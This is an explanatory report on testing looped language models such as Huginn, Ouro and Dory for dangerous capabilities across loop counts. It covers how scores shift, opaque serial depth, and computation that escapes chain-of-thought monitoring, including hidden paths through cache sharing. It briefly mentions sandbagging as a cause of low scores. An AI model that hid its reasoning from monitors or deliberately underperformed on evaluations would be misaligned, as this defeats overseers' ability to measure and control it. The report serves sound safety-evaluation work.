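# Testing for dangerous capabilities in AI models whose internal recurrence depth can be changed

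## What is variable recurrence depth, and what does capability elicitation try to find?

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce a token, an ordinary model passes its internal state, a long list of numbers, once through a fixed stack of layers. A looped, or recurrent-depth, model passes the state through some or all of its layers several times. The number of passes is the recurrence depth, or loop count, r. In several published models, whoever runs the model can raise or lower r after training without changing the weights, the numbers learned in training.

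This complicates safety testing, because a score at one loop count may not hold at another. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) ran their model Huginn at several loop counts with the same weights and prompts. At 4 loops it answered about 23% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions on which guessing earns 25%. At 32 loops it answered 38%. An evaluator who tested only at 4 loops would report no sign of the ability. If the questions had been about making a nerve agent, and a company had released the model based on its score at 4 loops, anyone able to change one number in the configuration could have reached abilities that the test missed.

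Most evidence about the effect of recurrence depth comes from small open models tested on ordinary benchmarks. Any conclusion about dangerous abilities in large models is an inference from those results.

### The recurrent-depth design

Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight layers, in three groups. Two layers form the prelude, which turns the input text into an internal representation. Four layers form the core, which loops. The last two form the coda, which turns the final state into a prediction. For a sequence of input tokens x and a loop count r, the computation runs as follows:

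e = P(x)

s₀ ~ N(0, σ²I)

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, …, r

p = C(sᵣ)

The prelude P computes the embedding e. The program then draws a starting state s₀ at random from a normal distribution, with 5,280 numbers for each position in the text. The core R runs r times, each time taking the embedding and the previous state and returning a new state. The coda C converts the last state sᵣ into p, a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks a token using these probabilities and starts again for the next position.

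The random start and the repeated use of e come from earlier work on networks that solve problems by iteration. Geiping and colleagues compare the core to gradient descent, a method that finds the minimum of a function in many small steps and needs the data at every step. If e entered only at the beginning, the result would depend only on the starting state. The random start pushes training towards a core whose state settles in the same place wherever it starts, and once the state has settled, further loops should change little.

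The effective depth is the total number of layer applications in one forward pass, counting each repetition. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) calculates it as the prelude layers, plus r times the core layers, plus the coda layers, where r is the number of loops. For Huginn this is 2 + 4r + 2, so the effective depth is 20 at 4 loops and 132 at 32 loops, and would be 260 at 64 loops, all with the same eight sets of layer weights. Looping saves storage but not computation. The core has about 1.5 billion parameters, and applying it 32 times brings the computation per token close to that of an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters.

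Effective depth measures how much computation a model does, but by itself it is weak evidence of ability, because repeating a layer usually improves a model less than adding a new one. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe this as the field's long-standing difficulty: with N times the training computation, a model with N times the parameters usually outperforms one that loops N times.

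### Why the loop count can change after training

The equations don't fix r, so a programmer can always add another loop, but whether the result is useful depends on training. If the developers had always stopped at 32 loops during training, the coda would have learned to decode only s₃₂, and it might decode the state after 4 or 64 loops poorly.

Geiping and colleagues therefore drew the loop count at random during training. The program first draws τ from a normal distribution with mean log(32) − 1/8 and standard deviation 1/2. It then sets the loop count r to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean e^τ. Most loop counts fall below the average of about 32, but a few are much higher. All the text in a small batch uses the same loop count, so that processors working in parallel finish together. To save memory, the program computes gradients through only the last eight loops.

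These formulas imply that roughly one draw in a thousand was at 4 loops or fewer, and around one in twenty at 64 or more. The model was therefore rarely trained at 4 loops, which probably explains some of the gap between 23% and 38% on ARC-Challenge. The gap might be smaller for a model trained often at 4 loops.

Random sampling is also not enough. In the second of two failed training runs, Huginn predicted held-out text equally well at 1 loop and at 32, because the core had learned early on to ignore the state it received. The developers changed the placement of the normalization layers and cut the learning rate, and in the third run extra loops improved the model's predictions. Between 180 billion and 800 billion training tokens, its scores at a single loop barely changed while its scores at 32 loops kept rising, so almost all of the gains from later training were accessible only through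 repeated passes.

Later developers have varied this training method. *RecurTrace* (2026) keeps the same kind of random draw, with a mean of about four loops and a cap of eight, so about 10% of forward passes use one loop and about 20% use six or more. NVIDIA first trained Dory1.0-4B (Fishman, Sun and colleagues, *Dory1.0-4B*, 2026) on 4.5 trillion tokens as an ordinary model without loops. The developers then drew one, two, three or four loops with equal probability, and forced about a tenth of the parallel workers to run a single loop at every step. They did this so that a server could run one set of weights at any of the four settings, choosing the setting for each request.

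*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, a model from a group led by ByteDance. Ouro loops its whole stack of layers, 24 in the smaller version and 48 in the larger. During training it makes a prediction after every loop, rather than only after a randomly drawn number of loops. All of these predictions contribute to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, so the model is trained directly at every depth up to the maximum.

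A small additional component, the exit gate, sets the weight of each prediction. After loop t it reads the state and outputs a number λₜ between 0 and 1, the probability of stopping there if the model has not stopped already. The probability of having stopped by loop n is then

1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ)

and at the last permitted loop it becomes 1. When the model is in use, it stops at the first loop where this total reaches a threshold that the operator has chosen. Such a rule is called early exit, and it can give easy tokens fewer loops than hard ones. Left to itself, the training would drive the gate towards always using the last loop: later loops have lower loss, so they gain weight, so they improve further. Zhu and colleagues add a term that rewards a spread of exits. In a second stage they freeze the rest of the model and train only the gate, so that it continues where another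 loop has been lowering the loss by enough.

Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro with eight loops for the first 3 trillion of its 7.7 trillion tokens, then reduced the number to four when the loss began to spike. Other papers often incorrectly describe it as a model trained with at most four loops.

### Loops, written reasoning and latent thoughts

Looping is easy to confuse with two other ways of giving a model more computation. One is chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate reasoning as text before its answer. Every step passes through tokens that a person or a monitoring program can read. With looping, the model runs the extra loops before it produces a token, and they leave no text.

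A model can loop several times for each token of a long written chain of reasoning, and some evidence suggests that looping can replace some of the writing. On four benchmarks of agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, Fishman and colleagues found that Dory wrote 1.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens at one loop as at four.

Latent-thought methods also keep reasoning out of the text, but they carry it from one position in the sequence to the next. In Coconut, as Zhu and colleagues describe it, the final hidden state at one position becomes a "continuous thought" that serves as input at the next, and the model can chain many such steps. In the basic looped design, the loops stay within one position. Huginn starts each new token from a fresh random state and gets information from earlier tokens through attention, as every transformer does. Raschka, who writes on language-model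 architecture, makes the same distinction between looped transformers and older recurrent neural networks, which pass a hidden state from token to token.

The distinction is not firm, because Geiping and colleagues could start each token from the final state of the previous token without retraining the model. On average, the state then settled one or two loops sooner. An operator may switch on this carrying of state across tokens, so an evaluator would have to record that setting alongside r.

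### Public looped models

Most looped models after Huginn use far fewer loops. Gao and colleagues' Loopie uses two. It repeats each layer before moving to the next, while the other models run through a whole block before repeating it. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (Nanbeige LLM Lab, 2026) also settled on two loops, because more brought small gains and made training much slower and less stable. *ARLoop* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained its largest model with three.

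| Model | Source | Loops during training | What repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn (3.5B) | Geiping and colleagues | Random, mean about 32 | 4 of 8 layers |
| Ouro (1.4B and 2.6B) | Zhu and colleagues | 8, later 4 | Whole stack |
| Nanbeige4.2 (3B) | Nanbeige LLM Lab | 2 | Whole stack |
| Loopie (6B and 20B) | Gao and colleagues | 2 | Each layer in turn |
| Dory1.0 (4B) | Fishman and colleagues | 1, later random from 1 to 4 | 40 of 72 layers |
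| ARLoop (1.2B) | Yao and colleagues | 3 | Whole stack |

A model can perform a deep computation with few loops. The larger Ouro model reaches 192 layer applications with four loops, more than Huginn reaches with 32 loops, and Dory also reaches 192 at its fourth loop. The loop count can also matter when its range is narrow. *One Model to Loop Them All* (2026) presents Koi-4B, which uses the same weights at every loop count but scores from 18 to 29 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks, depending only on that count.

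Figures for trained depth need checking against the original paper. Yao and colleagues describe Huginn as trained with up to 64 loops, and Gao and colleagues say that it uses 32, but the original paper specifies a random distribution of loop counts with an average and a long tail. The distribution is more useful to an evaluator because it shows which depths were common in training and which were rare.

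A model trained at a fixed loop count can sometimes run at other counts later, depending on its architecture. In ARLoop, every layer application has its own learned vector, which it uses to select among the results of earlier loops. Training at three loops produces no vectors for a fourth, so nobody could add a fourth loop just by editing a configuration file. Dory has no parameters tied to a particular loop, and its developers could run it past its training range without modifying it.

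The Information reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, which would make it the largest commercial case. Raschka thinks this is likely but notes that there is no official confirmation.

### What elicitation looks for

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out serious cyberattacks or helping someone build a biological weapon. Developers and governments use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. The evaluation is meant to find out what a capable and determined user could do with the model, more than how the model typically performs under standard conditions.

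Capability elicitation tries to bring out the best performance the model can reach. S(r, c) is the model's score at loop count r under conditions c, which include the prompt, worked examples, tools, the software around the model and any further training. Elicitation looks for the largest S(r, c) over all combinations of r and c that a realistic user could afford. Apart from sampling error, any single test gives a lower bound on that maximum, so a high score shows that the model has the ability. A low score is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because a poor choice of r or c could also produce a low score.

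The second case is under-elicitation, where a fault in the test makes the model score lower than it could with better settings, prompts, tools or training. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, can produce the same low score, but better settings may not fix it.

Huginn's score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, depends on both the test conditions and the loop count. With 32 loops, it ranges from 25% to 42%, depending on whether the prompt contains worked examples, whether there is a system prompt, and how strictly the grading program checks the answer's format. With one loop, the score is zero even with worked examples. An evaluator who tested only at that depth could miss what the model can do, however much they improved the prompt.

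The best recurrence depth also depends on the prompt. On ARC-Challenge, Huginn stopped improving at about 8 to 12 loops without worked examples, but kept improving up to about 32 loops with 25 to 50 examples in the prompt. An evaluator who tested depths without examples, fixed the depth at 12, and then improved the prompt would miss the best combination.

### Trained, deployed and available depth

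The phrase "the model's depth" can refer to three quantities. Trained depth is the loop count, or range of counts, that the developers used during training. Deployed depth is the count or range that the released product uses. Available depth is the highest count that someone who controls the model could afford to run.

Dory shows how far apart these depths can be. It was trained at depths from one to four loops. If a company offered it at two loops to keep its service cheap, its deployed depth would be two. But Fishman and colleagues also ran the base model at six and eight loops, and the scores stayed close to those at four. Running a model with more loops than in training, without changing its weights, is called depth extrapolation. Dory's available depth is therefore at least eight, and a safety test of only the company's product would cover just one of those eight settings.

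Even the operator can find it hard to say what depth a deployed model runs at. With early exit, the depth varies from token to token, and the software may not work as the design suggests. Raschka points out that the released code for Ouro computes every configured pass and only then selects which one supplies the output.

Available depth depends on who has the weights. If the developers publish them, anyone who downloads the model can choose r. If the model runs only on a company's servers, only the company or someone who steals the weights can choose it. Available depth also depends on the price of running more loops, which can fall after release. Going from two loops to eight about triples Dory's work, from 112 layer applications per token to 352. Memory used to be a second obstacle, since a looped model ordinarily stores a separate record of past tokens for every loop. Dory can keep only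 the last loop's record, so it needs no more memory at any r than it does with one loop. At four loops, this changed benchmark scores by between −2.1 and +0.4 points.

Users also differ in how much they can afford to spend on each answer. A company with millions of requests a day has to watch the cost of each one. Someone who wants the answer to one dangerous question can pay many times as much for it, and may reasonably choose a depth that no commercial service would offer.

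## How is internal computation measured when tokens do not show it?

Evaluators often limit how long a model can reason by capping the number of tokens it may write. This works reasonably well for an ordinary model, which does about the same amount of computation for every token. A looped model can do many times as much computation under the same cap, because extra loops add no tokens. Evaluators therefore need another way to measure the computation behind each answer.

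### Operations per token

The simplest measure is arithmetic. In an ordinary model each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass costs about two operations per parameter. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* extends this rule to looped models by counting the looped weights once for every loop:

operations per token ≈ 2 × (N_once + r × N_rec)

N_once is the number of parameters outside the loop, and N_rec is the number inside it. Geiping and colleagues put each at about 1.5 billion for Huginn, excluding 0.5 billion in the table that converts tokens to vectors. At 32 loops the formula gives 2 × (1.5 + 32 × 1.5), or 99 billion operations per token. At 64 loops it gives 195 billion. A 500-token answer would therefore take about 50 trillion operations at 32 loops and 98 trillion at 64, though the transcripts would be equally long.

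The formula leaves out attention, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* gives figures for a 20-layer model with 1.1 billion parameters, which needs 3.1 billion operations per token with 4,000 tokens of context and 5.3 billion with 16,000. Running the 16 middle layers eight times raises these figures to 20 billion and 34 billion. Looping also uses more memory. An 80 GB accelerator can hold 105 conversations of 4,000 tokens for the ordinary model, but only 16 for the looped one.

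An operation count helps estimate cost, and so which depths an attacker could afford, but it does not separate work a model can do in parallel from work it has to do in order. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, with a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 11 billion of its 91 billion parameters on any one token. The two models use similar numbers of parameters per token, but the paper's software found a longest chain of 11,268 sequential steps in Gemma and 4,096 in the other model. The mixture-of-experts calculation used a much shorter text, but text length has only a small effect on these totals.

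### Opaque serial depth

Effective depth, the total number of layer applications, comes closer to measuring sequential work, but "layer" has no fixed meaning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether a normalization step should count as a separate layer, and whether an attention layer should count as deeper than a simple linear one. Effective depth also does not account for where readable text interrupts the computation. A model that writes a thousand tokens of reasoning passes through its layers a thousand times, but a monitor can read what it wrote after each pass.

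Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind define opaque serial depth to deal with both problems. They treat the model as a circuit, a network of simple operations called gates. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or applies a function to one number. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. Adding eight numbers takes a depth of 3, because four additions can happen at once, then two, then one. In general, adding n numbers takes a depth of about log₂ n, so widening a model adds little depth compared with adding layers.

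The depth of a neural network is then the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function and is not too large. Without the size limit, every function would have a shallow circuit, because the circuit could look up the answer in a giant table covering every possible input.

The last step is to mark some points in the circuit as interpretable, such as the tokens the model writes. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one interpretable point and the next. For an ordinary model, this is the depth of a single forward pass, however long its chain of thought. Coconut feeds hidden states back in place of tokens, so a thousand latent steps make its opaque serial depth a thousand times that of a single pass.

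The number of sequential steps matters to an evaluator because it may limit how much a model can plan internally. Under widely believed conjectures in complexity theory, shallow circuits of reasonable size cannot solve certain problems, including a general form of planning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning within one forward pass and would have to write some of it down. The theorems apply as problems grow without limit, so they don't show how many steps a particular cyberattack or act of sabotage would need.

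### Redwood Research's version

The definition leaves open which points count as interpretable. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposed a specific rule in a blog post in September 2026, which Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turned into a paper. Tokens count as interpretable if they meet three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce them by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
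- Developers have not added new kinds of output, such as hidden states or invented tokens.
- Developers have not modified the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data.

Ordinary reinforcement learning does not break these conditions, even if it makes the chain of thought unreadable in practice. This is deliberate, because it lets a company calculate the depth from the model's design alone, before training. A model can therefore have a low opaque serial depth and still write reasoning that nobody can follow.

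Sheffield and colleagues also allow more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit values, and cap the circuit at 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer they give an approximate formula:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the hidden size (how many numbers represent each token), S is the length of the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. In a looped model, a repeated layer counts toward L each time it runs.

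Huginn has a hidden size of 5,280 and was trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, so each layer application adds 4 × 13 + 12 + 17 = 81 steps. The short formula assumes typical proportions inside each layer, but a longer version with Huginn's actual dimensions gives the same result. The last column below is 81 multiplied by the effective depth.

| Loops | Operations per token | Effective depth | Approximate opaque serial depth |
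|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 billion | 8 | 650 |
| 4 | 15 billion | 20 | 1,600 |
| 32 | 99 billion | 132 | 10,700 |
| 64 | 195 billion | 260 | 21,100 |

These estimates leave out the small component that combines the input with the previous state at the start of each loop. It would add about 14 steps per loop, or roughly 4%.

Sheffield and colleagues found no open chain-of-thought model with a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, passes 17,000 at 52 loops. Without looping, a developer would have to add many layers to reach that depth, and depth has grown slowly in open models. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that doubling depth through looping equals years of ordinary growth. But a developer could also use looping without adding depth, for example by replacing a 120-layer model with one that makes two passes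 through 60 layers.

Huginn at 64 loops is not more capable than the largest open models. The figure of 21,100 is an upper limit on the sequential work that the design permits, and the model may use much less. If Huginn's state has already settled by loop 32, one could argue that a 32-loop circuit computes nearly the same function, and that the true depth is closer to 10,700. The definition doesn't clearly resolve this. Sheffield and colleagues accept a circuit whose differences don't materially affect the model's outputs, but they reject a shallower model that only matches the original's benchmark scores.

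The numbers also depend on which version of the measure someone uses. For Gemma 3 1B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a limit of 4,490 by hand and 5,728 with their software. A worked example by Sheffield and colleagues gives about 1,900 for the same model's 26 layers. Huginn's 10,700 is not comparable to the 11,662 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues report for Gemma 3 27B, because the two figures measure different things.

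Operations that take little compute can also inflate the measured depth when they happen to run in sequence. Sheffield and colleagues say this is why DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets a high depth, and they regard it as a flaw in their definition. They are more concerned about Kimi-K3, whose depth per layer is also high, because its depth comes from a change to how the model carries information between tokens.

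A model with a variable loop count has no single depth to report. Sheffield and colleagues think the greatest depth used in practice matters most, but they also see value in the typical distribution of depths and in the greatest depth that is feasible and still performs well. The first corresponds to the top of the deployed range. The last is close to available depth, but it also requires that the extra loops do something useful, which only testing can establish.

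### When the loop count does not limit depth

The table assumes that opaque computation ends when the model writes a token. Some memory-saving methods break this assumption. Usually, each loop has its own record of past tokens (the KV cache), so loop 1 of a new token reads only what loop 1 stored for earlier tokens.

Huginn's developers also proposed sharing the record between loops. Suppose the model runs ten loops per token but has room for only five records, so loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored. The first loop of the next token then reads a state that has already been through five loops, and that token adds five more before its own sixth loop stores a result. No token gets more than ten loops, but information can follow a hidden path that grows by five loops with every token. By Redwood's formula, the path would be about 1.6 million steps long after 1,000 tokens. Sheffield and colleagues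 confirm that opaque serial depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens under this design.

The same thing happens if an operator carries Huginn's final state over from one token to the next. Dory's memory-saving mode, which keeps only the last loop's record, probably has a similar effect because it lets early loops read the results of late ones.

A model with a long path available does not necessarily reason along it. Huginn's developers offered cache sharing as an option at inference time, and a model is less likely to use a channel that was absent in training. But an evaluator would still need the cache settings, as well as r and the number of tokens, to know how much opaque computation the system allowed.

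### What one more loop is worth

None of these measures shows how much an extra loop improves the model. Two lines of research give conversion rates, one from loops to parameters and the other from layers to the length of tasks a model can do.

*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (April 2026) compares repeated layers with new ones. Its 116 training runs cover an ordinary 20-layer model and looped models that run a block of layers r = 2, 4 or 8 times. All of them have an effective depth of 20. The looped models have two layers before the loop and two after it, so the repeated block has eight layers at r = 2, four at r = 4 and two at r = 8. Models of the same width therefore use nearly the same number of operations per token and differ mainly in how many separate weights they have.

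The study fits one equation to all the runs:

L = E + A / (N_once + r^φ × N_rec)^α + B / D^β

L is the loss on held-out text, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The exponent φ measures how much repeating a block helps. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four separate blocks, and if it were 0, the extra passes would add nothing.

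The estimated exponent is 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. Four passes through a block are therefore equivalent to 4^0.46, or about 1.9, separate blocks, and eight passes are equivalent to about 2.6. A looped model with 410 million parameters and r = 4 performs like an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as an ordinary model with 1 billion.

To check whether the result holds at larger scale, the study trained one model with r = 1 and one with r = 4 on 47 billion tokens, using about 20 times as much computation as the largest runs in the main set. The looped model (r = 4) had a loss 0.061 nats higher (nats are the natural-logarithm unit of prediction error), so it gave the correct next token a probability about 6% lower on average. The gap in the smaller runs was similar, between 0.05 and 0.08 nats.

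The exponent φ depends on the model's design and training method, and it can vary widely. When the model learned from only the later half of its loops, φ fell from 0.45 to 0.38. A richer connection between loops, with two parallel streams of information, raised it to 0.65. Huginn learned from only the last eight of its loops, of about 32 on average, so its exponent may well be low, but the study did not test Huginn.

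For safety purposes, the biggest gap in this evidence is about reasoning. On tests of knowledge and reading comprehension, a repeated layer was worth somewhat more than the overall loss suggests, though still less than a new layer. On math problems and simple reasoning tasks, the differences between models were no larger than the noise between runs. The study therefore does not show whether loops are worth more for the multi-step problems that matter in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

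*Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) provides the other conversion rate. It measured the time horizons of models that answer without writing any reasoning. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success. Across 35 models with public weights, the paper found that doubling this horizon took 4.2 times as many parameters or 1.3 times as many layers.

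The horizons are uncertain. Sheffield and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to elicit a model's best performance without a chain of thought. A model may be able to find the answer in one pass but not use its full ability when told to answer immediately. Fine-tuning it on similar tasks could fix this, but heavy fine-tuning could also teach it new abilities. The measured horizons could therefore be too short or too long.

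Applying these rates to a looped model would be a mistake, because an evaluator could use them to argue either that extra loops are alarming or that they hardly matter. In Huginn, for example, going from 32 to 64 loops almost doubles the effective depth. If repeated layers counted as ordinary layers, the rate of 1.3 would predict a time horizon about six times as long. But under the scaling law, with φ = 0.46, the same change raises Huginn's equivalent parameter count by about 31%, from 8.9 billion to 11.7 billion, and the rate of 4.2 would then predict a horizon only 14% longer.

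Neither prediction is sound. The 35 models in *Think Fast* differ in much more than their layer counts, since models with more layers usually have more parameters and often better training. The factor of 1.3 describes how these properties vary together, so it does not isolate the effect of adding layers. Each layer in those models also has its own weights, whereas a repeated layer uses the same weights each time.

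The scaling law covers repeated layers, but every model in that study was trained and run at the same fixed loop count. The exponent therefore describes a developer's choice between designs before training, and the study explicitly treats r as a design choice rather than something to scale up at test time. Raising Huginn from 32 loops to 64 involves no new training, and the core may have to process states that it rarely encountered before. The study's main runs also use no more than eight loops, and according to the study, its equation holds only until the gains from looping level off.

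Running the no-chain-of-thought tasks on one looped model at several loop counts would measure directly how the horizon changes, without either conversion. At least one person has set out to run the suite on Huginn, but no results appear to be public. Huginn may also be too weak for this test, since a model that fails nearly all the tasks at every depth would show no trend.

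## What happens to test scores when the loop count is changed?

Several developers have each tested a looped model on ordinary benchmarks at different loop counts without changing its weights. Scores usually rise steeply over the first few loops and then level off. Past the trained depth, scores stay roughly flat in some models and fall in others, in one case almost to zero.

### Huginn

Huginn's training used about 32 loops on average. Geiping and colleagues tested the finished model on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, and the table shows its percentage scores on four of them.

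| Benchmark | Guessing | 1 loop | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 loops | 32 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science facts) | 25 | 47.1 | 84.8 | 91.5 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50 | 55.3 | 65.1 | 70.7 | 74.0 | 76.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25 | 23.6 | 23.3 | 24.9 | 29.2 | 31.4 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 50 | 49.4 | 55.2 | 55.6 | 57.8 | 59.4 |

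Huginn gets close to its best SciQ score by 8 loops, but on MMLU it does no better than guessing at 8 loops and beats guessing only at 16. An evaluator who used SciQ to decide how many loops to run might have stopped at 8 and concluded that the model could not do MMLU.

Geiping and colleagues found the same contrast between easy tasks and tasks that require a written solution. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending for a short passage, 8 loops were enough for nearly the best score. Scores on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks) kept rising beyond 8 loops. They attribute the difference to how much reasoning each task needs.

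The test format probably also matters. In HellaSwag, the model only has to give the right ending a higher probability than three wrong ones. In GSM8K, it has to write a whole solution, and one wrong token can make the answer wrong. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens, errors are independent, and any error makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each token right 99% of the time then solves 37% of the problems, and one that gets each token right 99.9% of the time solves 90%. Extra loops that make each token only slightly more accurate could therefore raise the GSM8K score a lot.

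Mathematical text does not need more loops at every token, so the subject of a test is a poor guide to the depth it needs. In another experiment, Geiping and colleagues stopped looping at each token as soon as two successive loops gave nearly the same prediction. Huginn used 3.5 more loops on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics questions.

Some of Huginn's published scores may not be comparable across loop counts. The same paper reports a HellaSwag score of 45% at 8 loops and 65% at 32, but its plot shows the score near its peak at 8. On OpenBookQA, another science test, the score is 27% at one loop, 19% at 4, 24% at 16 and 39% at 32. Most likely, the figures for 4, 8 and 16 loops use raw accuracy, while the others correct for the length of each answer option. If so, Huginn's reported gap between 4 and 32 loops on ARC-Challenge may also be too large.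 MMLU and WinoGrande normally have only one scoring rule, so their curves are more reliable evidence.

The paper gives a GSM8K score at 64 loops only for a second version of the model, whose weights are an average of the last 75 saved checkpoints. That version scored 47.2% under lenient grading, compared with 42.1% for the ordinary version at 32 loops. Because the weights and the loop count both changed, this comparison doesn't show how much of the 5-point difference came from the extra loops.

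Low scores at one loop are also hard to interpret. Geiping and colleagues trained a comparison model with the same architecture that always made a single pass through the core. After 180 billion tokens, it scored 46% on ARC-Easy, the easier half of the ARC questions. Huginn, after training on the same amount of text, scored 34% at one loop. Its lower score therefore comes partly from a lack of training at that depth, not only from doing less computation.

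### Ouro

Ouro's developers used four loops for most of its training. Zhu and colleagues tested both sizes at every depth from one to eight loops. They tested the base models, which have learned mainly to continue text, and "Thinking" versions, which they trained further on 8.3 million examples, mostly mathematics and code, to write out long reasoning. OlympiadBench contains olympiad-level science and mathematics problems, and AIME is an American mathematics contest with 30 questions a year.

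| Loops | 1.4B base, MMLU | 2.6B base, MMLU | 1.4B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 2.6B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 2.6B Thinking, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.21 | 51.55 | 2.22 | 18.96 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 60.43 | 67.63 | 59.70 | 68.59 | 52.00 |
| 3 | 66.71 | 73.57 | 70.67 | 75.56 | 70.33 |
| 4 | 67.45 | 74.60 | 71.55 | 76.44 | 64.70 |
| 5 | 66.64 | 74.43 | 72.30 | 71.85 | 57.00 |
| 6 | 65.77 | 73.79 | 69.48 | 69.19 | 56.33 |
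| 7 | 65.28 | 72.92 | 69.04 | 57.63 | 49.67 |
| 8 | 64.49 | 72.24 | 66.81 | 39.26 | 39.00 |

Most of the gain comes from the second loop. Between one loop and four, the smaller base model gains 26 points on MMLU, 19 of them from the second loop. According to *One Model to Loop Them All*, Koi-4B gains 11 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index over the same range, 8 of them from the second loop. Koi-4B also produces about a third fewer tokens at four loops than at one, so a complete answer takes only about 1.4 times as long, even though each token takes about twice as long.

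The best depth for Ouro is near four loops but varies with the model and the task. The smaller Thinking model does slightly better at five loops than at four on OlympiadBench and on AIME 2025 (47.0% compared with 46.3%). The larger one does better at three loops than at four on AIME 2024 (70.33% compared with 64.70%), but its scores at those depths on AIME 2025 are almost identical. These differences are small for such short tests. The AIME scores probably average ten attempts at each of 30 questions, so the larger model's gap on AIME 2024 would be 17 answers out of 300. The results show that the trained depth need not be the best one, but they are too noisy to locate the exact peak for a given task.

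Past four loops, scores drop by very different amounts depending on the model and the test. Between four loops and eight, the larger base model loses 2.4 points on MMLU, while its Thinking version loses 37 points on OlympiadBench, about half its score. Because both the training and the test differ, the comparison can't show which is responsible. But a low-compute multiple-choice test of the base model at different loop counts can show almost no change while the reasoning version's scores fall sharply. Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to training at four loops, though they also report that harmful responses kept getting rarer over the same range.

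The 1.4B Thinking model scores 2% on OlympiadBench at one loop and 60% at two, so a test at one loop would miss almost all of its ability in competition mathematics.

Average scores can also hide changes in individual answers. Zhu and colleagues asked the smaller Ouro model whether the questions in each of 1,000 pairs from the website Quora had the same meaning. Its answers at two loops matched those at four for only 361 pairs. Each loop after the fourth left nearly all the answers unchanged.

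Early exit is one of two settings besides the loop count that can distort these comparisons. With a specially trained exit gate, Ouro used 2.5 loops on average and scored about 66% on MMLU, almost as high as the 67% it scores with a fixed three loops. With a fixed two loops, it scores 60%.

The other setting is the cache, the stored record of past tokens. At four loops, the smaller base model scored 78.92% on GSM8K with a separate record for each loop. The score was 78.85% when Zhu and colleagues kept only the last loop's record while the model wrote its answer, but 18.73% when they kept only the first loop's. An evaluator who changed the cache to make room for more loops could mistake a drop in score caused by that change for an effect of depth.

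### Ouro at 20 loops

*Depth-recurrent LM probe artifacts*, a set of files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, covers a much wider range. It contains results from running the 1.4B base model at fixed depths from 1 to 20 loops, or up to 480 layer applications per token. The files are unreviewed and, according to their description, published as is.

| Loops | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
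|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (%) | 20.3 | 63.5 | 79.0 | 74.2 | 70.7 | 59.1 | 42.5 | 25.6 | 10.8 | 1.7 |

The score peaks at four loops and then falls at every greater depth tested. On MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, the score also peaks at four loops, at 73.2%, then drops to 67.0% at eight and 14.8% at fourteen. The run also included AIME 2024, but the base model never solved more than 3 of its 30 questions, which is too few to show much about the effect of loop count.

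The result at four loops gives some reason to trust the GSM8K setup. Yao and colleagues got 78.2% when they retested the model for their own comparison, close to the 78.9% that Zhu and colleagues report. The two agree less well on MATH-500, where Zhu and colleagues report 82.4%. The prompts, grading or answer-length limits may differ.

Scores collapse partly because the model fails to finish its answers. By 20 loops, its output degenerates into repetition and no longer ends. The run allowed 1,024 tokens for each GSM8K answer, and a response that never reached an answer counted as wrong. The headline scores do not separate unfinished answers from wrong ones, so the model may keep some ability at depths where its score is low, for example on multiple-choice tests that need no written answer. But a user who wants a working solution would get little from the model at 16 loops.

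The moderate decline up to eight loops matters as much to an evaluator as the collapse. At eight loops, the model solves about 90% as many GSM8K problems as it does at four. Someone who tested it only at eight loops would underestimate its score by 8 points and see no obvious sign that the setting was wrong.

### Models that change little past their trained range

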